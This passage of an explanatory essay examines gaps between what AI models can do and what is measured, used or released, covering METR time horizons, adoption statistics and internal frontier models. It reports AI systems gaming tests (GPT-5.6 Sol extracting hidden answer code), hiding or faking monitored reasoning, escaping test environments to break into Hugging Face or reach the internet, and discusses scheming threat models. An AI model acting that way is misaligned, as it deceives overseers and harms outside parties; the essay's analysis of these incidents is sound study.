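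The commenter was unconvinced because they had watched models fail at difficult bugs and unfamiliar code, and the failures looked like shallow thinking rather than poor prompting. They also objected that many elicitation methods depend on a person writing detailed instructions for a particular task. Some of the ability then belongs to the person, which is also why Greenblatt and colleagues exclude the dictionary prompt.

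Ryan Greenblatt, the first author of the password study, disagreed with Alfour for a different reason. His best guess was that the gap had stayed stable or shrunk since GPT-4, because developers had used large-scale reinforcement learning to get most of the easy gains. He limited this claim to tasks like those used in training, with roughly the same amount of inference compute as during training.

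Greenblatt proposed a rough upper limit on the elicitation gap for messier work with results that are hard to check. The limit comes from assuming that, with better elicitation, a model would do as well on messy tasks as it already does on comparable tasks it has trained for. To use invented numbers, if a model completes 80% of programming tasks with automatic checks but only 40% of equally difficult office tasks, the gap on the office tasks is at most 40 percentage points. The main difficulty is choosing tasks that are equally difficult, and Greenblatt acknowledged that it is hard to know how much carries over from one kind of task to the other.

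Another commenter accepted that such a bound may be useful but thought it too weak to give strong assurances of safety. Today's elicitation methods would probably fail on sufficiently advanced systems, and they might fail gradually. If they did, testers would see a slightly disappointing score and mistake it for a lack of ability.

The evidence participants discussed differed by type of work. One noted that Claude Opus 4 scored 67% on a programming benchmark with just a basic command-line tool, compared with 74% in a fuller setup. METR had worked hard on scaffolds for its own tests and gained less than it would have by waiting six months for developers to improve their post-training. This suggests that little untapped ability remained in programming, where companies have a strong commercial reason to look for it. Others pointed to experiments in which a model ran a small business or operated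 a computer, and made elementary mistakes that it made much less often in programming. They thought that far more effort on scaffolds and training would remove many of these mistakes. Their critics replied that models are simply worse at such tasks. The test scores would be the same under either explanation, so only putting in the additional effort could show which is right.

Greenblatt also guessed that much heavier spending on inference, if used well, could produce abilities that would otherwise arrive 6 to 12 months later, though at an impractical cost. He thought little more could be gained beyond that, partly because GPT-5's high reasoning setting was already fairly expensive and "probably not a terrible use of inference compute". A commenter rightly objected that a reasonable use of money can still be far from the best one.

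A later forum post estimated that, with good elicitation, public models had a 50% time horizon of between a month and several years on programming tasks that are easy to check. METR's estimate for the leading public model at about that time was 12 hours. The two figures may not measure the same thing, because METR excludes tasks that divide neatly into parts, such as a year-long project that many people could finish by working a few hours each. With an unlimited budget, a model might finish an enormous project of that kind but still be unable to handle a single long problem that can't be divided.

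### Can an old model catch up?

One participant in the debate suggested taking the best models from 6, 12 or 18 months ago, applying every elicitation method now known, and seeing whether they reach the level of today's models. If they do, much of today's ability was already present in the old weights. If they don't, either the new training mattered more or nobody has yet found the right method, so the test would give only a lower bound on the older models' ability.

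The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes an experiment that resembles part of this test. METR asked six models to speed up the training of a small language model, using a public project in which volunteers had already cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. Each run had a budget of up to $10,000 for computing and other operating costs. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, both from August 2025, turned out to be random noise. Two newer models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, made real improvements of about 1% and 1.5%.

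Money alone did not bring the older models up to the newer ones' level. But the experiment covers only one task, which volunteers had already optimised heavily. METR was comparing the cost of AI and human work rather than trying every possible way to improve GPT-5. A proper test would need a team to work as hard on the old model as its developer did on the new one, and companies have little commercial reason to pay for that.

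### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

A measurement can also depend heavily on how the tester scores it. In June 2026 METR (2026) published three time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol from the same set of runs. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its standard scaffold. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or breaks the task's rules to improve its score. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

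| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the lowest figure, 11.3 hours, is about the same as Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon, while the highest, 270 hours, is nearly seven working weeks. If time horizons double every four months, this roughly 24-fold difference corresponds to about a year and a half of progress, more than Greenblatt expected from heavy inference spending.

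None of the three rules measures the intended ability well. A model that cheats might have been able to solve the task honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure can understate its ability. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for finding a loophole, which is a worrying ability but not the one the test was designed to measure. Discarding the attempts removes all the results for several of the longest tasks, which are the most informative for a strong model, and this is why the confidence interval is very wide.

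METR considers none of the figures robust. It still concluded, based on other benchmark results from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI progress, that Sol could not fully automate AI research. OpenAI had the right to review and approve the report, although METR did not change its conclusions in response. METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### Harder tests and weaker judgement

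METR's tests had become too easy even before Sol. To estimate a time horizon, testers need tasks that the model fails as well as tasks it passes. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so METR's estimate of 12 hours had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. The choice of statistical method also began to matter more. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting a single modelling mistake had lowered recent models' results by up to 20%. By May it was warning that its tests gave unreliable results above 16 hours.

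On 20 November METR published results from a harder set of tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that abilities useful for AI research are improving fast and becoming harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relies on reporting by The Information, says that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. Time horizons were still doubling about every 3.6 months.

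The new tests also included work that calls for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, describes two examples. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the weak results on open-ended tasks.

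By Greenblatt's method, the gap between models' results on checkable tasks and on judgement tasks is a rough upper limit on what better elicitation could recover. That gap may now be growing, as models get better at long tasks with definite answers while many of their judgements remain poor. Reinforcement learning works less well where success is vague or slow to confirm, so developers have probably drawn out less of whatever judgement the models have. It is equally possible that the models have little judgement to draw out. Good examples unlocked hidden abilities in the password experiments, but reliable examples of good research judgement are much harder to collect than correct programs.

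### Can a company pass its own threshold unnoticed?

A dispute about Anthropic in November 2026 gives some support to Alfour's worry about thresholds. Anthropic had set a threshold of AI speeding up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. In August it said it didn't believe its models had reached that threshold. METR then spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data. METR found that by October Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. It attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI. Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded that the threshold "has already been crossed", according to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

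Outsiders can't properly check that conclusion. The range includes values well below two. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed the most important evidence from the public version, saying it could help competitors. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell by how much.

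The case also differs from the one Alfour described, because Anthropic's staff were already using the models' abilities every day. The difficulty was measuring the combined effect of those abilities on research. A company can therefore fail to notice that its models have crossed a threshold even when they have no undiscovered abilities.

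## Why is so little of the available ability used?

Anthropic's researchers use their models all day, but most people who can buy a good model use it for much less than it seems able to do. This is called the adoption gap. OpenAI attributes it to a lack of skill, tools and incentive. Others think new technologies always spread slowly because firms, rules and habits have to change first. Still others think much of the gap isn't real, because models do worse at real work than on benchmarks.

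### What OpenAI counted

For *Ending the Capability Overhang*, OpenAI counted the reasoning tokens that ChatGPT produced per monthly active user on the Plus plan. These subscribers pay $20 a month and all have the same reasoning models and tools. The subscriber at the 95th percentile used seven times as many reasoning tokens as the median subscriber, and almost three times as many per message. If the same people account for both figures, they also sent more than twice as many messages.

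The average OpenAI employee used 15 times as many reasoning tokens as the median subscriber, even without counting work in Codex. OpenAI takes this as a sign that the sevenfold figure understates the overhang. But this comparison sets an average against a median, and a few very heavy users can pull an average far above what most people use.

OpenAI also compared more than 70 countries and found that subscribers in the leading ones used three times as many reasoning tokens as those in the lagging ones. Pakistan, Morocco and Vietnam ranked highest, ahead of many richer countries. The differences were largest in programming. Users in Singapore sent over three times as many programming messages per person as those in a typical country, while users in the leading countries for information and creative media sent only 46% more. In OpenAI's *How countries can end the capability overhang*, George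 Osborne, the former British chancellor who runs the OpenAI for Countries programme, concluded that income alone doesn't explain the gap.

Another possible reason for the ranking comes from the method note in OpenAI's report. A twenty-dollar subscription takes a larger share of income in a poor country, so subscribers there may be unusually keen users. Pakistan's position might then reflect who subscribes there and be a poor measure of how well the country as a whole uses AI. OpenAI still considers its estimates conservative because they leave out the more expensive Pro plan and abilities available only through the API.

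A more basic problem with the sevenfold figure is that it compares two groups of users, and neither group's use shows the limit of what the model can do. If every subscriber doubled their use, people would be using much more of the available ability, but the ratio would still be seven. The overhang would also appear to shrink if the heaviest users lost interest, because the ratio would fall.

Using more tokens also doesn't necessarily produce more value. With better settings, GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher on ARC-AGI-3 while producing less output. A subscriber who asks a muddled question five times will use more tokens than one who asks a clear question once. OpenAI's evidence on value comes from a survey of 9,000 workers at almost 100 companies, in which people who used more of ChatGPT's advanced features reported saving more time. The workers estimated their own time savings, and those whose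 jobs suit AI would probably both use it more and gain more from it.

OpenAI sells the remedy it recommends. The report advertises school programmes, skills certificates, cybersecurity services and help for health ministries, and lists 11 countries that had signed up for partnerships. OpenAI's *The work now within reach* describes pricing that lets customers "spend more as they find more value". This doesn't make the usage figures false, but the company chose a measure that counts heavier use of its product as progress. Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor had earlier advised journalists and policymakers to stop deferring to industry insiders about the future of AI, because insiders have a record of making claims that suit their commercial interests.

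### Untrained users and unfinished products

OpenAI's explanation, which distinguishes access to AI from "agency" (the ability and incentive to use it for real tasks), is still plausible. In late 2025, the company's *AI progress and recommendations* observed that most of the world still thought of AI as chatbots and better search. Someone who uses ChatGPT only to look things up has little reason to discover that it can analyse a spreadsheet.

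Among active users whose employers pay for ChatGPT Enterprise, 19% had never used data analysis, 14% had never used reasoning and 12% had never used search, according to a report by OpenAI. Poor performance can't easily explain why someone has never tried a feature. Good use can also take a lot of initiative. One of the report's success stories is Fleurique Franke, a Dutch doctor with about 4,300 patients, who built her own versions of ChatGPT to draft replies based on national medical guidelines. She checks and personalises each draft and estimates that the system saves her a third of her time, but most doctors won't build their own software.

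Simo therefore thinks the solution is a better product. Her plan was for ChatGPT to remember users' goals, connect to the services they already use and offer help without being asked. Companies would get a common system for deploying and supervising agents. If she is right, people will use more of the models' ability as the products improve, without having to become experts.

The Enterprise figures also limit how much this can explain. More than 80% of those users had tried each of the three features, so most of them knew the features existed. They may have used the features badly or had little work that suited them. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested a different explanation after meeting other finance chiefs at Davos. She said that deployment depends on returns, clean data and simpler systems, and called this "a change-management challenge, not a belief gap" (Estrada, 2026, *OpenAI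 CFO Sarah Friar*).

### Why electricity took 40 years

*AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, gives the fullest account of why organisations change slowly. Published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, it separates the invention of a method from the development of products, the decision to use them and their spread through society. Narayanan's slides of the same title give language models as an example of a method, an AI code editor as an example of a product, and people making simple apps with that editor as an example of early adoption. A breakthrough in methods can come suddenly, but the later stages have their own limits on how fast they can go.

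Electricity is a historical example. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station, electric power had little visible effect on productivity, even in factories that installed it. The large gains came after factory owners redesigned the buildings around production lines, gave workers more autonomy and changed how they hired and trained people. Nobody could work out the new arrangements in advance, so industries had to experiment.

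Narayanan and Kapoor expect something similar with AI. Much of what an organisation knows is unwritten, and privacy concerns make firms reluctant to share what they do record. Each firm may therefore have to learn for itself how to use AI in its more complex work. A company can release a product to everyone overnight, but people still need time to change their routines and learn where it fails.

Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study which found that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. In a 40-hour week, that is an average of 12 to 84 minutes per worker. The study estimated that this raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies that people were about 25% more productive while using AI. It also reported that generative AI had spread faster than the personal computer, which 20% of adults used within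 three years. Narayanan and Kapoor object that this comparison doesn't account for hours of use or the high price of early computers. These figures predate today's models.

Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence on high-stakes decisions comes from about 50 systems that predict how individuals will behave, for purposes such as setting insurance premiums or assessing whether a defendant will reoffend. Most use simple statistical methods that are decades old, and none uses the kind of neural network behind language models. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety is a major reason for this, since it is hard to anticipate how a complex model will fail.

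"AI as Normal Technology" gives the example of the health-software company Epic's tool for predicting sepsis. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of the facts it used to predict sepsis was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics to treat it. The case shows why hospitals should be careful, but it is weak evidence of unused ability, because the hospitals did adopt the tool and it lacked the ability its tests had suggested.

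*AI as Normal Technology* therefore supports two explanations. It also argues that benchmarks tend to measure the tasks that are easiest to mark. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam, which rewards remembering the law. Preparing a legal filing is harder to mark because it calls for judgement, and lawyers can reasonably disagree about what makes a good one.

*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on LessWrong, accepts that the effects of AI may be gradual at first, but calls it a non sequitur to conclude that AI is therefore like earlier technologies. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, still defended the comparison in July, but said it holds "unless and until" something like self-improving AI breaks the pattern. He added that no laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work.

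### Nine minutes at Google

In *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam argues that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what models can do at work. He uses data from Google and OpenAI on how often AI succeeds at tasks the companies' staff give it. At Google, models reached an 80% success rate only on tasks that would take a person about nine minutes. At OpenAI the figure was 16 minutes, after Naam raised it to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools.

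Estimates based on benchmarks were about six hours for Google, 41 times as long, and about nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times as long. If Naam is right, a manager who gives the models only short, simple tasks may be making good use of them.

Part of the difference comes from how testers define the length of a task. METR times skilled people who are new to the project, whereas an OpenAI researcher already knows the code. Naam reports that familiarity could make someone up to ten times as fast. If the full tenfold difference applied, the benchmark estimates would still be three or four times too long, down from 33 or 41 times.

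The 16-minute figure also depends on the 80% standard. OpenAI published the underlying data in its November update to *Research acceleration* (2026). TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives the unaided success rate on tasks of two to four hours as 46% in October, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. At a 50% standard, OpenAI's agents could therefore handle tasks of roughly two hours, many times longer than 16 minutes. A 50% success rate may be enough for a researcher who can spot a failed attempt quickly, but even 80% may be too low for someone who has to check every line.

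Measures of unaided success also leave out work that a person and an agent finish together. OpenAI's September report, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), found that people stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. An agent that needs one correction during a day's work can still save a person most of the day. But agents can also waste time, because work that looks finished sometimes contains mistakes that take a lot of effort to fix, as TechRadar notes.

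Agents completed 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 35% of those that involved launching one and 25% of those that involved writing software for running models. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) also reports OpenAI's warning that some of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate. Success rates will rise without any improvement in the models if researchers learn to avoid tasks that agents fail, and may fall even as the models improve if researchers start trusting agents with harder work.

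This uncertainty matters most for Naam's claim that the gap between benchmarks and real work is growing. He accepts that rapid doubling would soon close a large gap. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 20 months if task length doubles every four months. But he finds that the length of task OpenAI's agents could handle grew much more slowly than that between June and October. Earlier evidence points the other way. A review of METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* reports that messy tasks were harder for AI than for people, but that AI improved at a similar rate on messy and neat tasks. Naam's data are newer but cover only five months at one company. In his September essay, *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he acknowledged that forecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same.

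### Which explanation fits the record?

OpenAI's researchers are the best available test of why AI is underused, because they face few of the usual obstacles. They understand the models, have the company's best tools and don't have to persuade a sceptical employer to let them use AI. In October the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices. Agents still failed to complete more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks on their own. Poor training or management can't explain that result, so at least some of the apparent adoption gap comes from the limits of the models.

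The same researchers also changed their habits quickly. According to OpenAI, the median researcher used coding agents only modestly at the start of 2026, but was using more than $600 worth a day by mid-August and roughly four times that by October. Agents were succeeding more often over the same period, so researchers may have used them more because they had become more useful. The change took months at an AI software company, and would probably take much longer at a hospital, which has to protect patients and satisfy regulators.

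Figures for the wider economy are harder to interpret. In the US Census Bureau's survey, the share of firms using AI rose from about 18% in November 2025 to 22% in July 2026. All three explanations predict a slow rise, so this trend doesn't favour any of them. The survey also counts a firm that uses AI once a fortnight the same as one that has reorganised its work around it.

McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, is more informative because it covers both use and results. Among companies with revenue above $1 billion, 40% were scaling up their use of agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. But the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. This counts against OpenAI's view that deeper use brings value, at least in the short run. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect this delay, since factory owners also paid for electricity long before they profited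 from it. The share could also have stayed flat because the agents did poor work, or because competition forced firms to pass the savings on to customers.

In programming, much of the gain from AI is lost between writing code and getting people to use the software. MIT Sloan reported in September 2026 that the economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang had found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding increase in downloads. These programmers were already using AI heavily, so persuading them to use it more would not obviously help.

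This result could occur even if the AI's code is good. Suppose that writing code is 36% of the work of producing a release, and AI makes that part 2.8 times as fast while the rest takes as long as before. The total time falls to 0.64 + 0.36/2.8, or about 77% of what it was, and output rises by 30%. The 36% is invented, but the example shows how output can rise much less than coding speed when planning, testing and review don't get faster. OpenAI expects the same in its own research, with people spending more of their time on the tasks that are hardest to automate. To find out whether slow organisations or poor code are to blame, researchers would need to know how much of the extra code reviewers rejected and how much was still waiting for review. Neither slow organisations nor poor code explains the flat downloads, which may just mean that people didn't want more software.

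Narayanan and Kapoor note that some occupations have changed quickly, with substantial job losses among copywriters and translators. In those jobs the text is often the whole product, so a customer can switch to a machine without reorganising anything else. They also cite experiments that gave professionals an AI tool and measured its effect on realistic work. The benefits were generally modest, which suggests that people who have access to the tool and a reason to use it still get only some of the ability that benchmarks imply. These experiments used older models, so they need repeating with current ones.

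The skills explanation is strongest for people who have never tried a feature, and the slow-reorganisation explanation is strongest for large firms and regulated work. For long research tasks, evidence from inside OpenAI suggests that much of the supposedly unused ability doesn't exist. Some of it probably does, since researchers there keep increasing their use. They also have models that customers can't buy. In an internal poll described by Infobae, 27 of 28 researchers said they would rather work with OpenAI's newest internal model than with a mid-career human engineer and a model from 2024. The difference between their use of AI and an ordinary subscriber's therefore reflects both the adoption gap and the release gap.

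## How far ahead are the models that developers keep internal?

Somebody already knows about the abilities that make up the release gap, so the company could measure the gap by running the same tests on its internal and public models. Outsiders have to infer its size from announcements, leaks and what employees tell journalists.

The gap can exist even when the public and the staff use the same model. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), a guide for AI companies, counts work with a public model as internal use if the version inside the company has enhanced capabilities, wider access or weaker safety filters. For example, developers often experiment with a "helpful-only" version that never refuses a request, so its users can get help that the public version would refuse to give.

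### Why developers hold models back

The most routine reason is testing. According to the same guide, leading companies use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months while they test them for safety and improve them before a possible release. The cost of running a model also matters. In March, Fortune (2026) described a draft blog post exposed by a data leak at Anthropic. In the draft, the company announced a new tier of models, larger, more capable and more expensive than any it sold, and said it had finished training the first one, Claude Mythos. A company may want time to make such a model cheaper before offering it widely.

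A released model is also easier to copy, because competitors can collect its answers and train their own models on them, which is called distillation. According to *Release tension*, an article on staged releases, Anthropic complained in February 2026 of "industrial-scale" distillation campaigns by three Chinese companies.

In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, an Apollo Research report, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) give a commercial reason for keeping models internal that could eventually outweigh the others. If a model can do the work of AI researchers, who are scarce and expensive, its developer may earn more by using it to develop the next model than by selling it. Selling it would also give competitors the same help. Stix and colleagues therefore expect some companies to release less as they approach human-level AI, and perhaps to keep some models internal for good.

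Developers sometimes keep a model internal because it fails safety tests. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. According to Infobae's *Empleados de Anthropic y OpenAI temen que sus modelos más potentes* (2026), OpenAI confirmed on 18 November that it was holding the model back to gain more time, and said it now required stronger evidence of good behaviour during training. The confirmation establishes that the model exists and missed its scheduled release, but not how much more it could do than GPT-6 Astra, which customers already had.

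### What the models do in the meantime

Companies use their internal models mainly to build the next ones. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) list uses such as AI research, engineering, producing training data, evaluating models and safety research. They cite Anthropic's statement that its staff widely used Mythos during the later stages of the model's development, and OpenAI's statement that a research team used Codex to monitor and debug Codex's own training. Anthropic also reported that Mythos Preview made its staff four times as productive on average, but outsiders cannot repeat the measurement.

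Delaying a model's release could be more valuable to a developer that uses the model in its own research. Suppose a company holds a model back for three months. If its research continues at the usual pace, it gains three months of progress that the public doesn't have. If the model doubles that pace, the company gains six months' worth.

Stix and colleagues think internal models may also have weaker safeguards than public ones. Safeguards often make a model less capable, and a company has less commercial reason to perfect a model that only its employees will use. Staff may therefore discover a dangerous ability by accident while working with the model. A model that does AI research also needs computing power and access to the company's code, and the company may let it change that code, including the code for training its successors.

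The report describes two ways this could go badly. A "scheming" model, one that secretly pursues goals its developers didn't intend, might use its position to influence later models. Or the company might accumulate economic and political power before a government noticed. Stix and colleagues concede that much of this is speculative, since in 2025 they found no public evidence of what permissions internal models had.

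*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) gives one reason outsiders see so little. Most legal duties begin when a company releases a system, although California, New York and the EU have started to ask for reports on internal use. The paper also argues that any single check, such as an input filter or an occasional audit, may miss the combined effect of a system that can call on other AI systems, rewrite their code and start training runs.

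Charnock and colleagues propose that companies report how internal models score on a few research benchmarks at every major update, or at least every 90 days, and what share of their internal computing goes to these models. Regulators or trusted auditors could receive the sensitive parts. Some outsiders have already had access to internal systems. David Rein of METR, for example, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring system and found several new vulnerabilities. But such inspections test a company's safeguards, and the public still doesn't learn how far ahead the company's internal models are.

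### From six months to one

The best-known delay between internal use and public release is GPT-4's. Stix and colleagues cite OpenAI's statement that the model was available inside the company for six months before its release in March 2023. They also cite an Anthropic employee who told a journalist that in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT came out, the company had a model that was just as capable. The employee's account is the only evidence for that model's capability, whereas outsiders could test GPT-4 once it was public, although OpenAI had spent the intervening months changing it.

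A more recent delay looks shorter. On 1 August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented results from an internal version of Astra on problems where nobody had made progress on the main question for at least ten years. GPT-6 Astra began to reach customers on 3 September. The delay was at least a month, because the model must have existed before it produced the results.

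At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, an internal model one month ahead of public ones could complete tasks about 1.2 times as long, and one six months ahead could complete tasks about 3.2 times as long. This assumes that internal models follow the same trend as public ones, which outsiders can't confirm.

### 722 manuscripts from an unnamed model

The largest body of public evidence on an unreleased model is a collection of mathematical results from an "internal frontier model", which OpenAI announced on 6 October 2026 in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The same model was behind the company's disputed claim in September to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The collection contained 722 manuscripts in 372 groups. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups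 of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, and an average result took about as much computing as three hours of reasoning in ChatGPT Pro. If each group answers one problem and all the answers are correct, the model solved about 9% of the problems.

Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error and revised 14 others. According to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, a company representative told Retraction Watch that OpenAI had published about half the results without fully verifying them.

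The strongest check uses Lean, a programming language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof, and anyone can rerun it without trusting OpenAI. By late November, Lean proofs covered about 42% of the main results, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Mathematicians still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem and that the result matters. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his field, number theory. He found seven relevant, and only one had a Lean proof.

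Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he is more sceptical about how OpenAI obtained them. The company told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. Sutherland, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, advises treating that claim as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can repeat the work. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve, which would show whether its failures are predictable.

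OpenAI's account warrants some caution. In October 2025 one of its managers announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, when it had found existing solutions in the literature (The Decoder, *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*). OpenAI also released the new results while preparing to sell shares to the public. In February, it had taken part in a fairer test. For *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), it ran an internal model on ten research problems set by experts who already had the solutions and could mark its attempts.

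Even if every manuscript were correct, the collection would not show whether a public model could have solved the same problems. To measure the gap, somebody would have to give the same 4,000 problems to a released model with the same amount of computing. Released models can do at least some work of this kind. Meta says that mathematicians used its Muse Spark, through the ordinary chat window, to help solve five open problems, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026).

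Anthropic's best mathematical result has better outside support. Levent Alpöge presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years, which he produced with help from an unreleased research version of Claude. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library say they have verified the proof. The check establishes that the theorem is true, but not how much of the work Claude did or whether a public model could have done as much with the same specialist guiding it.

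### More than two dozen anonymous insiders

More than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI told Axios that the companies hold unreleased models far more powerful than anything they have released (Mills, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, 24 November 2026). Many employees no longer believe the companies can release these models safely. Some want to keep future models internal, and some want to stop training new ones.

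According to these sources, the strongest models are hard to contain in tests. They have become better at cheating to earn rewards in training, and they write down less of the reasoning that researchers use to monitor them. In some cases the written reasoning is a cover story.

So many people gave similar accounts that one disgruntled employee is unlikely to have invented the story. But readers can't tell how many of them had used the models themselves, and alarmed people may be more willing to talk to a journalist. "Far more powerful" is also vague, since it could describe a model that solves problems no public model can, or one that does the same tasks much more reliably.

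Neither company confirmed a figure. An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and mentioned a delay to one model's pretraining for security reasons. As examples of the models' power, Mills gives the mathematical results and some serious safety incidents, so outsiders who want to test her sources' claim have to go back to that evidence.

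### An internal model can still affect outsiders

In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Mills attributes the attack to unreleased models. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in before OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely source, and METR later investigated the agents' behavior. The incident is easier to verify than most claims about internal models because the evidence doesn't come only from the developer.

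Smaller incidents had a similar cause. Ta Nea's *OpenAI και Anthropic έφτιαξαν μοντέλα AI που τρέμουν να βγάλουν στην αγορά* (2026) describes an internal OpenAI model that was supposed to share its results in the company's private chat. Instead, it spent an hour looking for weaknesses in its test environment and then posted a public request on the code-hosting site GitHub. In September another internal system used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October.

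The incidents are weak evidence of how far ahead internal models are in general. An agent with few restrictions may do damage that an equally capable public model would not, because the public model refuses the task or lacks the access. The incidents do show that a company can expose other people to a model's abilities without selling it to anyone.

### Competition pushes models out

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November, seven weeks after the news that it had shelved GPT-6.1. This suggests that companies are not keeping their best models to themselves, since releases should then have become rarer. Exame notes that the new models are separate from the unreleased systems that worry employees, but neither company has announced that it will stop releasing its strongest models.

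Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* (2026) describes how Google, Anthropic and OpenAI overtook one another within months. Business customers were avoiding long commitments to any one model, so a company that held back a new model for too long could quickly lose them. Preparations to sell shares added to the pressure in the autumn. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had to persuade investors that they were growing fast while assuring governments that their models were safe. OpenAI compromised by releasing GPT-6 Astra broadly but limiting its most powerful cyber abilities to trusted testers. The gap between what developers have internally and what the public can use can therefore be small for office work but still large for breaking into computers.

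A competitor can also close the gap by releasing a similar model. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the company's Logan Graham told Axios that others would release models with similar capabilities in 6 to 18 months. By his estimate, the public would have a comparable model within that time even if Anthropic never released Mythos.

The pace of research inside the companies is another test, because a model far ahead of the public ones should greatly speed up its developer's progress when used to build its successor. In late summer 2026, Anthropic still found no sustained doubling of its research pace due to AI. METR later estimated a speedup of about twofold, which is still well below the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic staff had reported with Mythos Preview. Researchers may spend the time they save waiting for experiments to finish, and an internal model can be far ahead in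 mathematics without being much better at deciding which experiment to run.

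## Why can a release change things suddenly?

Developers improve their models a little at a time, but outsiders see the improvement only when a new version comes out. If a company releases a model every three months, its customers get three months of progress in a day. Four mechanisms can turn that small step into a large one. A new interface can open an existing ability to many more people, which closes part of the adoption gap. Copying can spread a model's weights or the methods for improving it, which closes part of the release gap. A user can run many copies of one model at once. And a small gain in reliability can let a model finish a long task that would be useless half done.

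### A text box for everyone

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Customers of its API could already buy much of the same ability, but they usually had to write a program to use it. ChatGPT needed only a web browser, so the number of people who could try a language model grew far more than the model's ability did.

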